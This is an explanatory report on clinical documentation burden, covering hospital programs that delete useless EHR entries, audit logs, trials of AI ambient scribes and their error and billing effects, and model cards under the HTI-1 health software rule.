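Total minutes are a poor guide to how heavy a requirement feels. Suppose a rule requires doctors to ask about smoking at every visit, and the answer takes 15 seconds to enter. A doctor with 20 visits a day spends five minutes on it, or about 18 hours over a working year of 220 days. A yearly security risk assessment might also take 18 hours. The practice can give the assessment to a manager to do in a quiet week, but the smoking question comes up 4,400 times, usually while a patient is talking. Requiring an AI developer to justify every training run in writing would be like the smoking question, while requiring a single safety report for each release would be like the yearly assessment.

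**Frequency** depends mainly on the mandate. Payers and regulators decide whether a practice must record something once a year or at every visit, and the doctors in Li and colleagues' study had about ten visits a day. Software designers can also increase it, as they did with the assessments every eight hours for nurses on 12-hour shifts.

The time each entry takes depends mostly on the software and on who does the typing. The same requirement may take one click, a search through three screens, or no time if a device sends the reading. A mandate still sets how much there is to enter. *Behavioral Phenotypes in Electronic Health Record Use by Primary Care Providers* cites a finding that doctors with longer notes spend 39% more time in the EHR after hours.

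Record software interrupts doctors through the way it presents requirements. Arndt and colleagues describe "hard stops", screens that block a doctor from continuing until they, for example, confirm that they checked a patient's drugs after a hospital stay. The rule behind such a screen may be sensible, but a nurse could often do the check before the visit. Record work also takes time from the patient during the visit. In 211 primary care visits that observers watched for *Electronic Health Record Time Allocation Among Primary Care Clinicians*, clinicians spent 35% of each in-person visit on the EHR, or about eight of 24 minutes.

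Whether clinicians see an entry as useless depends on the mandate and on what happens to the answers. They tolerate a lot of typing when a colleague will need the information that night, but they resent filling in a box for an insurer when nothing comes back to them. Better software can speed up or automate such an entry, but only the body that requires it can drop it or show clinicians what it does with the data.

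## Hospitals that cut entries, and logs that record automatically

Often the hospital itself requires an entry. Managers add a field to the EHR to monitor a new policy or satisfy an inspector, and seldom check later whether anyone uses the answers. Hawaii Pacific Health, a nonprofit group with four hospitals, had been adding to its software for more than ten years when it asked staff what to remove.

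### "Getting Rid of Stupid Stuff"

The program began with an entry about hourly rounding, the practice of looking in on each patient once an hour. Nurses and aides recorded every visit by choosing from a list. Chavis (2019) reports in *'Stupid' Program Gets Results* that a few nurses asked about this entry and found that their colleagues had been clicking the first item without knowing what they had recorded.

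In October 2017 the group invited all its employees to nominate anything in the EHR that seemed "poorly designed, unnecessary, or just plain stupid". Ashton (2018), the group's chief quality officer, describes the effort in *Getting Rid of Stupid Stuff*. In a later article with the same title, Ashton explains that a small team read the emailed nominations and either acted at once or passed the request to a working group on that subject. Everyone who wrote in received a thank-you and, later, an email about the outcome. According to Chavis, the group refused some requests because the entries were needed for patient care, hospital operations or compliance. It then tried to explain to staff why those entries had to stay.

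Some nominations turned up simple mistakes. Nurses caring for teenagers had a line to fill in for "cord", meaning the stump of a newborn's umbilical cord. The software should have hidden the line 30 days after birth, but nobody had set it up that way. One nurse had to click three times for every diaper change, because the screen also covered incontinence in older patients. The group cut this to one click. Some units required a written head-to-toe assessment several times in a 12-hour shift, and the group reduced the number where published standards allowed.

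Ashton's 2018 article shows how far the requests from nurses and physicians had got:

| Status | Nurses | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completed | 68 | 19 |
| In progress | 27 | 2 |
| With a working group, or not yet started | 33 | 13 |
| Not possible | 18 | 8 |
| Total | 146 | 42 |

The group had therefore completed 87 of 188 requests and turned down 26. The 87 include changes such as the single-click diaper entry, so the group deleted fewer than 87 entries. By about 18 months after the launch, staff had sent in more than 350 nominations.

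The biggest reported saving came from deleting the rounding entry. Ashton estimated that each click took 24 seconds and that the entry took about 1,700 nursing hours a month across the four hospitals, roughly the work of ten full-time nurses. Those figures imply 255,000 clicks a month, or about 8,500 a day, which is plausible because hourly entries for some 350 patients would produce about that many. The 24-second estimate is less certain. If each click took only eight seconds, the saving would be under 600 hours a month. Ashton did not report measuring nurses' time after the deletion.

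The hospitals lost little by deleting the entry, because the clicks had never been a reliable sign that a nurse had visited. Managers told nurses that they would rely on the usual care notes instead.

Nurses sent in more than three times as many requests as doctors. Ashton suggests this is because nurses mostly fill in shared fields, while doctors write notes they have each customised. Deleting a shared field helps everyone who uses it, so a program like this can do a lot for nurses' forms but rather little about note bloat.

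The group also could not cut some entries. Nurses asked it to shorten the admission form, but it had already removed everything that regulators or payers did not require.

### Rules that no regulator wrote

An emergency doctor in Hawaii asked why staff printed a summary of each visit and then scanned it back into the computer. They did it because the patient signed the paper copy. The doctor's health system asked other health systems and its own lawyers what the signature was for, then dropped it. Staff had collected it for years, though no law required it.

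Berwick (2017), in *Breaking the Rules for Better Care*, describes an English hospital where staff who cycled to work signed a register at the front door. The hospital had stored hundreds of full registers in labelled boxes, but nobody there knew why. Zoe Radnor, a business school professor, traced the practice to the Second World War, when cyclists earned extra food rations for saving fuel.

Berwick's article also describes an attempt to count such rules. In January 2016, 24 North American health care organisations spent a week asking patients and staff which rule they would break or change to improve care, and collected 342 answers. Staff at the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which ran the exercise, sorted the rules by origin. Of these, 74 were actual laws or regulations, 211 were local policies that managers could change, and 57 were habits or misreadings with little or no legal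 basis. Managers could have changed about 78% of the rules without outside permission.

The 78% figure can't be applied to documentation, because most of the rules had nothing to do with records. Visiting hours topped the list, and only five people or groups suggested simpler paperwork. The organisers could not always tell whether a rule was a habit or a regulation, and Berwick warns against generalising from the results. Regulation may well account for a larger share of record-keeping rules, as Hawaii's admission form suggests.

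Still, other accounts of documentation describe the same pattern. AMIA has a category for "self-imposed" burden, which covers fear of lawsuits, misread regulations and habit. Incentives help explain it. An inspector may blame a compliance manager for dropping a field that turns out to matter, but a manager who keeps a useless field loses nothing, because nurses fill it in.

### Copies elsewhere, and whether the gains last

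Other hospitals soon borrowed the idea, sometimes under a softer name. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia launched "Getting Rid of Senseless Stuff" in 2020, according to Children's Hospital Association's *How to Get Rid of 'Senseless Stuff' at Your Children's Hospital* (2023). Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses using tech to 'dump the junk'* reports that Ballad Health, in Tennessee, received more than 200 submissions and resolved over a quarter of them. *Beyond Getting Rid of Stupid Stuff in the Electronic Health Record (Beyond-GROSS)* describes an extended version planned at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York.

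Seven units with 398 employees at Emory, in Atlanta, took part in a program to remove pointless work. *GROSS by the Numbers*, from Emory's well-being program, EmWELL, lists 629 submissions covering 407 distinct issues. Staff had resolved 156 of these, were working on 155, and had set aside 96 as out of scope or not feasible for now. Many of the successes concern equipment, such as replacing sharps containers and refolding bundles of gowns. One success added a record, because it was a new process that includes a daily attestation.

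UCHealth in Colorado measured its results more carefully when its Project Joy deleted 496 rows from nurses' flowsheets, the grids in which they enter observations. AMIA reports that nurses spent 18 fewer minutes in flowsheets per 12-hour shift, according to the software vendor's data. That saves each nurse only 2.5% of a shift, but it adds up to about 64,800 hours across the organisation.

Hardly anyone has checked whether such gains last. The best long-term evidence comes from a mental health hospital in Toronto. In 2018 it set up a team to fix doctors' problems with the EHR quickly, and it also introduced monthly meetings, training and dictation software. Tajirian, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Impact on Electronic Health Record Burden After Five Years*, surveyed the doctors again in 2023. About 59% thought the team had improved their use of the software, but the burnout rate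 had not changed significantly. Only half of the doctors replied, and there was no comparison hospital. The pandemic fell between the two surveys, so the program may have prevented a rise in burnout that the study could not detect.

In a toolkit on reducing documentation, AMIA advises hospitals to measure again some time after a change and expects that many will have to repeat the work. This makes sense because the pressures that led to the fields being added continue after a clean-up.

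### The 25 by 5 campaign

AMIA's national campaign, 25 by 5, also tried to address requirements that come from outside the hospital. It grew out of the 2021 symposium on documentation burden, and AMIA took it over in December of that year. Accounts of its target differ. The target in the symposium's title was a cut "by 75% by 2025". *25x5 Symposium Drives Ongoing Efforts to Reduce Documentation Burden on U.S. Clinicians*, from Columbia DBMI, the university department that helped to organise the symposium, gives it as "to 25% by 2025". Tajirian and colleagues give it as a cut of 25%, which would be a third of the size. AMIA's *25x5 Task Force* gives it as reducing the burden to 25% of its current level in the five years from 1 January 2022 to 31 December 2026.

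AMIA traces the target to a study in which American clinicians spent 75% more time on documentation than those in other developed countries. A 43% cut would close that gap. The target, which AMIA itself described as a stretch, covers only excess work, while the 43% covers all documentation.

The symposium produced 82 action items. Columbia DBMI sorted them by who would have to act:

- **Regulators and payers** should remove duplicate requirements, say what value an extra item adds, and accept a pointer to information that is already in the record. AMIA also wanted research into working out billing codes without using clinicians' time.
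- **Hospitals** should have clinical experts read the actual regulation before adding a field, and remove one requirement for each one they add. They should also put compliance text in a separate section of the note.
- **Vendors** should make their products work together, show clinicians which results they have already reviewed, and build tools that grade notes for length and repetition.

The campaign also ruled out shifting the work to someone else. AMIA's *25x5 Policy Reforms to Reduce Documentation Burden* (2023) lists this first among its requests to policymakers and applies it to patients as well. Without such a rule, a hospital could report a large cut in doctors' documentation while its nurses typed more.

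By the end of 2025 the task force had published its toolkit and two policy briefs, run training with vendors, drafted a list of technology priorities, and persuaded AHRQ to review the evidence. These are useful preparations, but they do not themselves reduce documentation. The campaign's survey of clinicians began in April 2024, more than two years into its five-year run, so it has no baseline for January 2022. Twiddy reports that in the first round, 75% of physicians had noticed no recent decrease in documentation time or effort.

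The survey has also become less reliable. *TrendBurden* (Strachna, Boventer and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,253 responses for the first round, 345 for September 2025 and 308 for June 2026. Participation is voluntary, so a change in the average score may only reflect a change in who responds.

Other surveys suggest that the burden remained heavy. In December 2025 the research firm KLAS found that 79% of acute care nurses lost time every week to unproductive charting, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *79% of nurses lose time to unproductive charting*. The survey covered 80,147 nurses at 179 organisations. Newman, Boventer and colleagues (2026), in *Doc Burden Executive Survey Summary*, asked health care leaders about their efforts to reduce the burden. Many reported progress, but according to the summary, improvements "often reflect faster documentation, not less documentation". The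 leaders also had limited authority to remove requirements.

### What an audit log records

Federal security rules for health information require hospitals and practices to record and examine activity in any system that holds patient data, mainly to catch people who open records without a good reason. Each time a clinician opens a chart, signs an order or edits a note, the software adds the user, patient, action and time to an audit log, with no extra work for the clinician.

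Researchers then began using these log entries to measure documentation burden. Wang and colleagues identified 135 articles on the subject and found that usage logs were the most common source of data, while direct observation was fairly uncommon. These logs are also the source of much of what is known about doctors' evening work in the software and about which notes their colleagues open.

The log records events, and researchers have to turn events into minutes. In this invented example, a doctor sees a patient while using the software:

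| Time | Line in the log | What the doctor does next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00:00 | Opens chart | Reads the last note |
| 10:00:50 | Opens blood results | Talks with the patient |
| 10:03:50 | Opens new note | Types two lines |
| 10:04:30 | Signs drug order | Phones the pharmacy |
| 10:06:30 | Closes chart | |

The chart was open for six and a half minutes, and the doctor spent a minute and a half of that reading and typing. If the software stops counting after 90 seconds without activity, as in the Wisconsin study of family doctors, it counts four and a half minutes. With a 30-second limit, it counts two. If the doctor had spent the three minutes after 10:00:50 reading a scan report without clicking or typing, the log would look the same, but the true figure would be four and a half minutes.

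Wang and colleagues found only limited and incomplete evidence that such measures are valid. Newman and colleagues report that vendors also restrict access to the detailed data, so a hospital may receive a total but be unable to check how the vendor calculated it.

### What logs miss, and how they mislead

A log doesn't record a phone call to the pharmacy or a conversation in the corridor about whether to operate. It also leaves out reasons. For example, it can show that a doctor cancelled a drug at 14:10 but not that the patient had developed a rash, unless somebody wrote that down. A log can also be wrong, as the government alleged in the eClinicalWorks case.

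Even accurate times don't show why a doctor spends less time on notes. If the time falls from 90 minutes a day to 60, the doctor may have stopped writing useless text, copied more of yesterday's note, or left part of the work to a nurse. AMIA's toolkit recommends also tracking other figures, such as the share of notes that clinicians finish on the day of the visit, to see whether a gain in one place has caused a loss in another.

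Spending a long time on documentation is not always a burden. *Evaluating Nurses' Perceptions of Documentation in the Electronic Health Record* reports on focus groups held after a hospital had cut its nursing documentation. Nurses estimated that they spent between 10% and 50% of a shift on records, and many considered this appropriate. According to the vendor's data, the average time in flowsheets alone was 31%. One nurse explained that the shift assessment took longest because "you don't want to miss things".

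Logs also let a hospital monitor its staff. According to the toolkit, many vendors collect these measures in the background for individual users. One symposium proposal was a tool that would grade each person's notes, compare individuals and departments, and schedule training. A hospital could use such a tool to find doctors who need help with the software, but also to rank doctors or build a case for dismissing one. Clinicians cannot opt out, because the log exists for security and they need the EHR to do their work.

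If a score affected pay or promotion, it would also become less accurate. A doctor who wanted to look efficient could copy more text forward, or write notes on paper and type them up quickly. Visit levels had a similar effect on notes. Hospitals could reduce this risk by giving managers only department-wide figures and letting only security staff see individual records.

### Deleting an entry or recording it automatically

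Hawaii's rounding entry shows how cutting entries and logging automatically can work together. Managers wanted to know whether nurses were visiting patients every hour, and had asked nurses to record this 8,500 times a day. Deleting the entry removed that work, and the nurses' other entries are still timestamped automatically. Managers can therefore see roughly when someone last recorded care for a patient, but not visits where nurses had nothing to record.

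Deleting an entry works when nobody can name a person who uses it. It saves time for both writers and readers because the page gets shorter. But somebody has to examine each entry, and a mistake can remove something that a colleague on another ward relied on, which is why Hawaii's team consulted several groups before larger changes. Hospitals also can't delete entries that a payer or regulator requires.

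Automatic recording suits facts that the software already has, such as the time, the user and the version of a document. Because it takes the writer almost no effort, nobody has a reason to keep the log short, and the log grows until people need special software to find anything in it.

An AI developer could use both designs. The software that trains a model can log who started each run, which data the run used and how the model scored on each test. EU law will also require some AI systems to keep logs while they operate. Engineers would then write only what software can't log, such as why they excluded a dataset or released a version that had failed a test. For every other field on the form, the developer could ask who reads the answer. If a field exists only because the legal department thinks a regulator might want it, the developer should check with the regulator.

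## Notes written by AI scribes

Even after a hospital has deleted useless entries and automated others, somebody still has to write the clinical note. Many American health systems now use ambient scribes, AI tools that listen to a consultation and write the first draft.

### From the conversation to the signature

*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, about the Cleveland Clinic's rollout, describes the usual sequence. The patient consents, and the clinician records the visit. The software transcribes the recording, and a large language model rewrites the transcript as a draft note. The clinician then reviews, edits and signs the draft in the EHR.

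Besides transcribing the visit, the model has to leave out small talk, put the patient's words into medical terms and work out who said what. It has only the audio, so examination findings reach the draft note only if the doctor says them aloud.

Errors can enter at each step. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports that a Dutch cardiology clinic's scribe transcribed the stomach drug pantoprazole as "plantenzorg", which means plant care. Another of the clinic's drafts contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" because the model had turned the patient's description of their cancer history into advice from the cardiologist.

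### What the trials measured

In an early study, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, burnout among 263 clinicians in six health systems fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days with a scribe. The study compared the clinicians only with themselves a month earlier, so some of the improvement may have come from novelty or other changes at work.

Two randomized trials tested scribes more strictly. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a two-month trial in which UCLA researchers randomly assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, Nabla, or their usual methods. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a University of Wisconsin trial in which 66 clinicians started using Abridge's scribe in three waves over 24 weeks. The order was random,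 and those still waiting served as the comparison group.

The largest study, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, was a nonrandomized comparison of clinicians at five academic health systems who had received a scribe with colleagues who had not.

| | UCLA | Wisconsin | Five health systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clinicians | 238 | 66 | 8,581, of whom 1,809 had a scribe |
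| Time on notes | Nabla: 9.5% less than the control group; DAX: 1.7% less, not significant | 20 minutes less per 8-hour day | 16 minutes less per 8 scheduled hours |
| Work outside normal hours | Not a main outcome | 11 minutes less, not significant | 3 minutes less, not significant |
| Burnout or exhaustion | Scores about 7% better with either product | 0.44 points lower on a five-point scale | Not measured |

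The Wisconsin times leave out a few extreme readings. With those included, the after-hours saving was statistically significant.

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users in the trial spent 41 seconds less on each note than before, while the control group became 18 seconds faster. The scribe therefore saved about 23 seconds on a note that took four and a half minutes. The doctors used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits, so if the whole saving came from those visits, it would be nearly 80 seconds per drafted note. At the five health systems, clinicians who used the scribe for at least half of their visits saved 27 minutes, but only about a third of those with access used it that often.

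Total time in the software fell by 13 minutes at the five health systems, slightly less than the reduction in time spent on notes. The researchers suggest that clinicians used some of the saved time to check documentation, answer messages or review results. In the simulation study *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a scribe cut documentation from 36.3% to 11.2% of the visit, but visits were not significantly shorter.

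AI scribes improve clinicians' well-being more than the time saved would suggest. Doctors using DAX saved no measurable time, yet their burnout scores improved as much as the Nabla group's. Xi's (2026) *Ambient artificial intelligence effectively reduced work exhaustion among healthcare providers* reports that in Wisconsin the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%, while professional fulfilment rose by a statistically insignificant 0.14 points. Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* cites one of the five-system study's authors, who said the minutes saved were unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout.

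Doctors may find it less tiring to look at the patient than to type during the visit. But everyone in both trials knew who had the scribe, and the Wisconsin clinicians had to be willing to use one, so participants may have reported feeling better partly because they received a tool they wanted. The UCLA researchers call their burnout results potential improvements that larger trials must confirm. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the certainty of the time savings as low because its pooled estimate is compatible with no saving.

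### What the drafts get wrong

UCLA's doctors reported that clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions or wrong pronouns. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) give counts in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*. At the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used a scribe for 7,545 notes in the summer of 2024 and checked 356 of the drafts, usually on the same day.

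The doctors found omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations, meaning statements the model had invented, in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the model wrongly included or misattributed something that was actually said. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. The doctors rated 5.3% of the drafts as containing an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One of these told a patient with ankle pain to start aspirin, which was not the plan. Another omitted the patient's report of weight loss and fatigue. The doctors found no faults in 68% of the drafts.

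These rates could be too low, because each doctor checked drafts of their own visits from memory. Omissions are especially hard to catch this way. A doctor can see at once that a diagnosis of diabetes is false, but nothing in the draft shows that the weight loss is missing.

The Veterans Health Administration compared AI drafts with notes written by people. It gave recordings of five simulated visits to 11 scribe products and, according to UW Medicine (2026), to 18 clinicians. Six raters, who did not know which notes came from software, scored the AI notes lower in every respect. The largest gap was in a case of back pain, where MDedge reports average scores of 20.3 out of 50 for the software and 43.8 for the clinicians. The recordings were deliberately difficult, with accents, background noise and a visit where both people wore masks, according to NEJM Clinician. The study also compared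 unedited drafts with finished notes, so it doesn't show how good the AI notes are after a doctor corrects them.

In the Wisconsin trial, the notes scored 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, but a language model graded them. The trial team also warned that the vendor could change the product at any time without notice, so a hospital's test results from March may not apply to the software its doctors use in June. Consultant360 reports that the team detected no such drift during the trial.

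### How much doctors change

The Davis researchers had editing data for 960 notes. The median doctor changed 9% of the words, and individual doctors' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Of the notes, 14.9% went into the record unedited.

A low editing rate may mean that doctors sign without reading, or that the drafts were good. Two-thirds of the drafts that doctors checked needed no correction, so 14.9% is not alarming in itself. If serious errors were as common in the unedited notes as in the rest, about 0.8% of all notes, or some 60 of the 7,545, would have entered the record with a serious error. The true number is probably lower, since doctors are more likely to edit a draft that is badly wrong.

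Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, selected 200 edited notes at the University of California, Irvine, and sorted 713 edits by subject. Tests and procedures featured in 40% of the edits, symptoms in 30% and medication in 27%. Changes of style or tone were much rarer, so the edits were mostly corrections to clinical content. One clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg, and others added "likely" before a cause that the draft had presented as certain. The study did not cover the errors that clinicians missed.

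*Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* explains some of the variation between doctors. Clinicians whose notes faced more scrutiny from payers and lawyers spent more effort correcting drafts or used the scribe only for sections they trusted.

### Longer notes or shorter ones

Whether scribes lengthen notes seems to depend on what they replace. Wong (2026), in *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes*, summarises a study in which documentation time fell modestly and notes grew longer. But in *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden*, notes written with a scribe were about 690 characters shorter, after adjusting for how ill the patients were. Doctors in that study spent 73 fewer seconds per patient on documentation during the shift and nine more seconds after it.

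The emergency notes were long without a scribe, averaging about 11,000 characters. A summary of a conversation can easily be shorter than a note full of copied and templated text. But it can easily be longer than the note of a family doctor who used to type four lines after a visit, because ten minutes of talk contains much more than four lines.

### Why billing rises with a scribe

Since the 2021 reform, listing more normal findings no longer raises the visit level, but a scribe can still raise it by recording more of the problems, tests and drugs that count towards decision making.

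Suppose a man's only problem is well-controlled high blood pressure, which makes his visit level 3. As he gets up to leave, he mentions that his reflux tablets still work, and the doctor replies, "Good, stay on them." A hurried doctor might type only a line about blood pressure. The scribe adds reflux as a second stable chronic illness with treatment continued, and the note now supports level 4. If the doctor considered whether he still needed the tablets, the scribe has recorded work that used to go unpaid. But the note would read the same if the doctor was just being polite and had made no decision about the reflux.

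Estimates of the extra income vary widely:

- Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, examined 1.2 million visits at the University of California, San Francisco. Doctors with a scribe billed more per visit and saw 0.8 more patients a week. Together these were worth about $3,044 a year per doctor, and insurers did not refuse more of their claims.
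- Rotenstein and colleagues put the gain at $167 a month, or about $2,000 a year.
- Bruce (2026), in *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs*, reports $1,004 a month per clinician at one health system, from a report by the Peterson Health Technology Institute.

The two studies with comparison groups found the smaller gains. Neither could separate better coding from upcoding.

A widely quoted analysis by the research firm Trilliant Health covers six health systems that adopted scribes. HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed* reports its main finding, that the share of visits billed at high levels rose between 2018 and 2024 by 12 to 20 percentage points for new patients and 7 to 12 points for established ones. But that period includes the 2021 reform, after which higher levels became more common even without scribes. San Francisco began introducing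 its scribes only in August 2023. Most of the rise could predate the software, and Trilliant says the causes are not clearly understood.

Supporters say AI scribes record more of the work that doctors had always done. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, a researcher named Oakes argues that doctors probably billed too little in the past because their notes were incomplete or they feared fraud charges. This fits the older finding that family doctors chose a billing level that was too low twice as often as one that was too high. In Wisconsin, the diagnoses on the bill also matched the scribe's notes better than they matched notes written by hand (6.87 out of 10 against 5.94).

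Insurers suspect that AI documentation tools inflate billing. DHI reports that nearly 70% of the actuaries in a PwC survey placed AI documentation and coding tools among their top three cost drivers, and that the actuaries describe a rise in billed severity without more work delivered. *Hospitals say they're losing the AI billing war* (Emerson, 2026) reports a Blue Cross Blue Shield estimate that AI-assisted coding had added $942 million to costs through 2025. That estimate covers hospital claims rather than office visits and comes from a party that pays the bills. According to Axios, insurers and providers in a Peterson working group agreed that coding had risen, but there were no good data for 2025.

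Probably both are happening. Researchers would have to compare recordings with signed notes to find out how much of each, but all of these estimates are based on bills.

### How insurers have answered

Some insurers have reduced payment without waiting for such evidence. Dai, Kvedar and Polsky report in *Policy brief* (2025) that from October 2025 Cigna automatically lowered many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supported the higher level. Aetna has applied similar reviews in one of its plans. The American Hospital Association objects in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) that these programs often cut payment without anyone reading the record. Maryland's insurance regulator fined Cigna $80,000 and told it to stop automatic downcoding, according to AASM's *States challenge private insurer E/M downcoding*.

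Dai and colleagues call this a coding arms race. If scribes raise the average level by 5% and insurers then cut the price of every level by about 5%, doctors with scribes earn about what they did before but still pay for the software. A small clinic that types its own notes loses about 5%. Automatic downcoding also treats the two versions of the reflux visit alike, although the doctor made a decision in one and a polite remark in the other.

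### From writing to checking

AI scribes reduce the effort of writing notes even more than templates and copying did, but colleagues still have to read every extra line. If a scribe makes a clinic note 100 words longer, a colleague reading 240 words a minute needs 25 more seconds to read it, slightly more than Nabla saved the note's author. If three colleagues read the note, they spend 75 more seconds in total, so the clinic loses time overall.

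Doctors also have to read the scribe's drafts. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* estimated that typing 248 notes by hand would have taken 17.4 hours, or about four minutes each, and that reading the drafts would take 3.1 hours, or 45 seconds each. Checking that a draft is accurate takes longer than reading it. Doctors in the study typically added 50 words to a draft and deleted none, so they evidently noticed that things were missing, but these counts don't show whether they noticed everything.

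Writing a note makes a doctor go back over the visit, which is part of what Lawrence Weed wanted from medical students. A doctor checking an AI scribe's draft can agree with each sentence without recalling anything the draft leaves out.

How well a doctor can check a draft note depends heavily on what they can compare it with. A doctor who signs each note before the next patient comes in still remembers the conversation, but one who opens twenty drafts at seven in the evening has mostly forgotten the morning's visits and relies on the drafts to recall them. A recording would help if it were kept, but according to the UCLA trial's registration, which Syfrah reproduces, Nabla did not store the audio. Dai and colleagues recommend random audits that compare recordings with signed notes, which would be impossible without stored audio.

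Doctors also need time to check the notes, but the savings from AI scribes tend to be used for other things. Clinicians at the five health systems saw about half a visit more per week after adopting a scribe, although no system required the extra visits. Health systems have also saved money by removing other people from note-writing. As its AI scribe spread, Wisconsin cut the number of clinicians using virtual scribes, people who write the notes remotely, from 250 to 35 and saved $4.4 million.

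A health system in Massachusetts kept human virtual scribes to review and finalize notes drafted by AI, as I.M. Matters (2025) describes. Clinicians' after-hours work fell by 41.7% within 50 days, according to *Large Language Models in Surgery*. The study was retrospective and measured working time and income rather than accuracy, so it doesn't show that the scribes' review caught more mistakes.

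Good drafts make careful checking harder to sustain. If one draft in twenty contains a serious error, a doctor with 20 patients a day should find about one each day and has a reason to keep looking. If better software reduced that to one in a thousand, the same doctor would find one about every ten weeks, and would probably start to skim long before then. Each remaining error would then be more likely to reach the record. The US Government Accountability Office's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) warns that the accuracy of these tools may be difficult to verify.

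Legal responsibility gives doctors some reason to keep reading the notes that AI drafts for them. Shryock (2026), in *Your AI scribe is saving you time*, points out that every such note carries the doctor's signature and that lawyers and auditors are starting to read these notes closely. But lawsuits are rare and come years later, which weakens this incentive when the next patient is waiting.

Hospitals could test whether doctors check AI-written notes. Taylor and colleagues propose watching for changes in the share of notes that doctors leave unedited. This is easy to track but ambiguous, because an unedited note may be either accurate or unread. A hospital could also put a known error into the draft note for a simulated visit and count how many doctors correct it. Dai and colleagues would ban auto-accept settings and require doctors to actively review diagnoses and billing items. These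 rules would block the easiest way to sign an unread note, but a doctor can click through a confirmation screen as quickly as a drug interaction warning.

If an AI developer had a model draft its safety test reports, the engineer who ran a test could check the draft against the stored results that same afternoon. A compliance officer who received forty reports at the end of the quarter, without the results, could catch few factual errors.

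## Model cards: voluntary practice and the repealed health software rule

AI developers usually write model cards by choice, and neither payment nor permission depends on the contents. American health software became an exception in January 2025, when ONC, the office that certifies EHR products, began requiring vendors to describe in detail each predictive tool they supplied. ONC repealed the requirement in October 2026, partly because it had seen no evidence that anyone used the descriptions.

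### The 2019 proposal

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2019) proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*. They wanted every trained model to come with a card and considered the test results its most important part. A model that is right 95% of the time overall may do much worse for one group, so the card should report results separately by characteristics such as age and sex, and by combinations of them.

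"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes a sample card for software that detects smiles in photographs. When the software labeled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. Anyone planning to use it in a care home would need the figure for older men, which an overall average would hide.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and doubted that anyone could soon standardise the format enough to prevent misleading cards.

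### What developers leave out

Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish an AI model, displays the model card as the model's front page. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the site's heavily downloaded models had a card. Developers filled in the section on training most often, and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often.

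The training section is quick to write because developers already know how they trained the model. Evaluation takes extra testing, and a list of limitations may put users off. In the same study, adding detailed cards to 42 popular models that had poor ones or none was moderately associated with more downloads. That gives developers some reason to write a card, but little reason to disclose weaknesses in it.

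Many models on the site are adaptations of other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced these relationships among 1.86 million models. It found that the cards became shorter and relied more on templates and automatically generated text from original models to their adaptations.

In hospitals, templates and copying made notes longer, partly because payers once rewarded the extra text. Nobody pays for a long model card, so developers who use templates have no financial reason to lengthen their cards. Copying carries much the same risk in both settings, though. If a developer adapts an English news summariser for Spanish medical letters and copies the old test results into the new card, readers will see good scores from tests that included no medical letters.

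Language models can now draft model cards too. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Generation of Model and Data Cards*, built a system that finds relevant passages in a model's research paper and code and writes a card from them. They reported gains in completeness and faithfulness to the sources. But the system can only draw on what the developer wrote down, so the card will omit any bad test result the developer never mentioned.

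Automatic drafting also makes a complete card weaker evidence that the developer took care. Filling in a card by hand helped practitioners in Yang and colleagues' study think about their system's design, but a developer who accepts a generated card can skip that thinking.

### Thirty-one facts about one tool

In late 2023, ONC finalized a rule, known as HTI-1, that added its requirement to the certification program. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) calls it the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. The rule covered tools such as alerts for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and scores that estimate a patient's risk of returning to hospital. For each tool, the software had to give users access to 31 pieces of information, called source attributes. The California Attorney General (2026) compared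 them to a nutrition label.

The rule sorted the 31 items into nine groups. This table shows how a vendor might have filled them in for an invented sepsis alert:

| Group | Items | Example entry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer and output | 4 | Name and contact details; the vendor paid for development; a score from 0 to 100; the score is a prediction |
| Purpose | 4 | Early warning of sepsis; adults on general wards; for nurses and doctors; informs the decision to order tests |
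| Cautions | 2 | Do not use for children or in intensive care; scores run high after surgery |
| Training data | 4 | 400,000 admissions, excluding stays under eight hours; uses age and sex; few patients over 85; all from three city teaching hospitals |
| Fairness | 2 | The vendor compared missed cases by sex and race, and retrained the model to narrow one gap |
| External validation | 4 | Tested at one suburban hospital; by a university team; patients mostly white; compared scores with later diagnoses |
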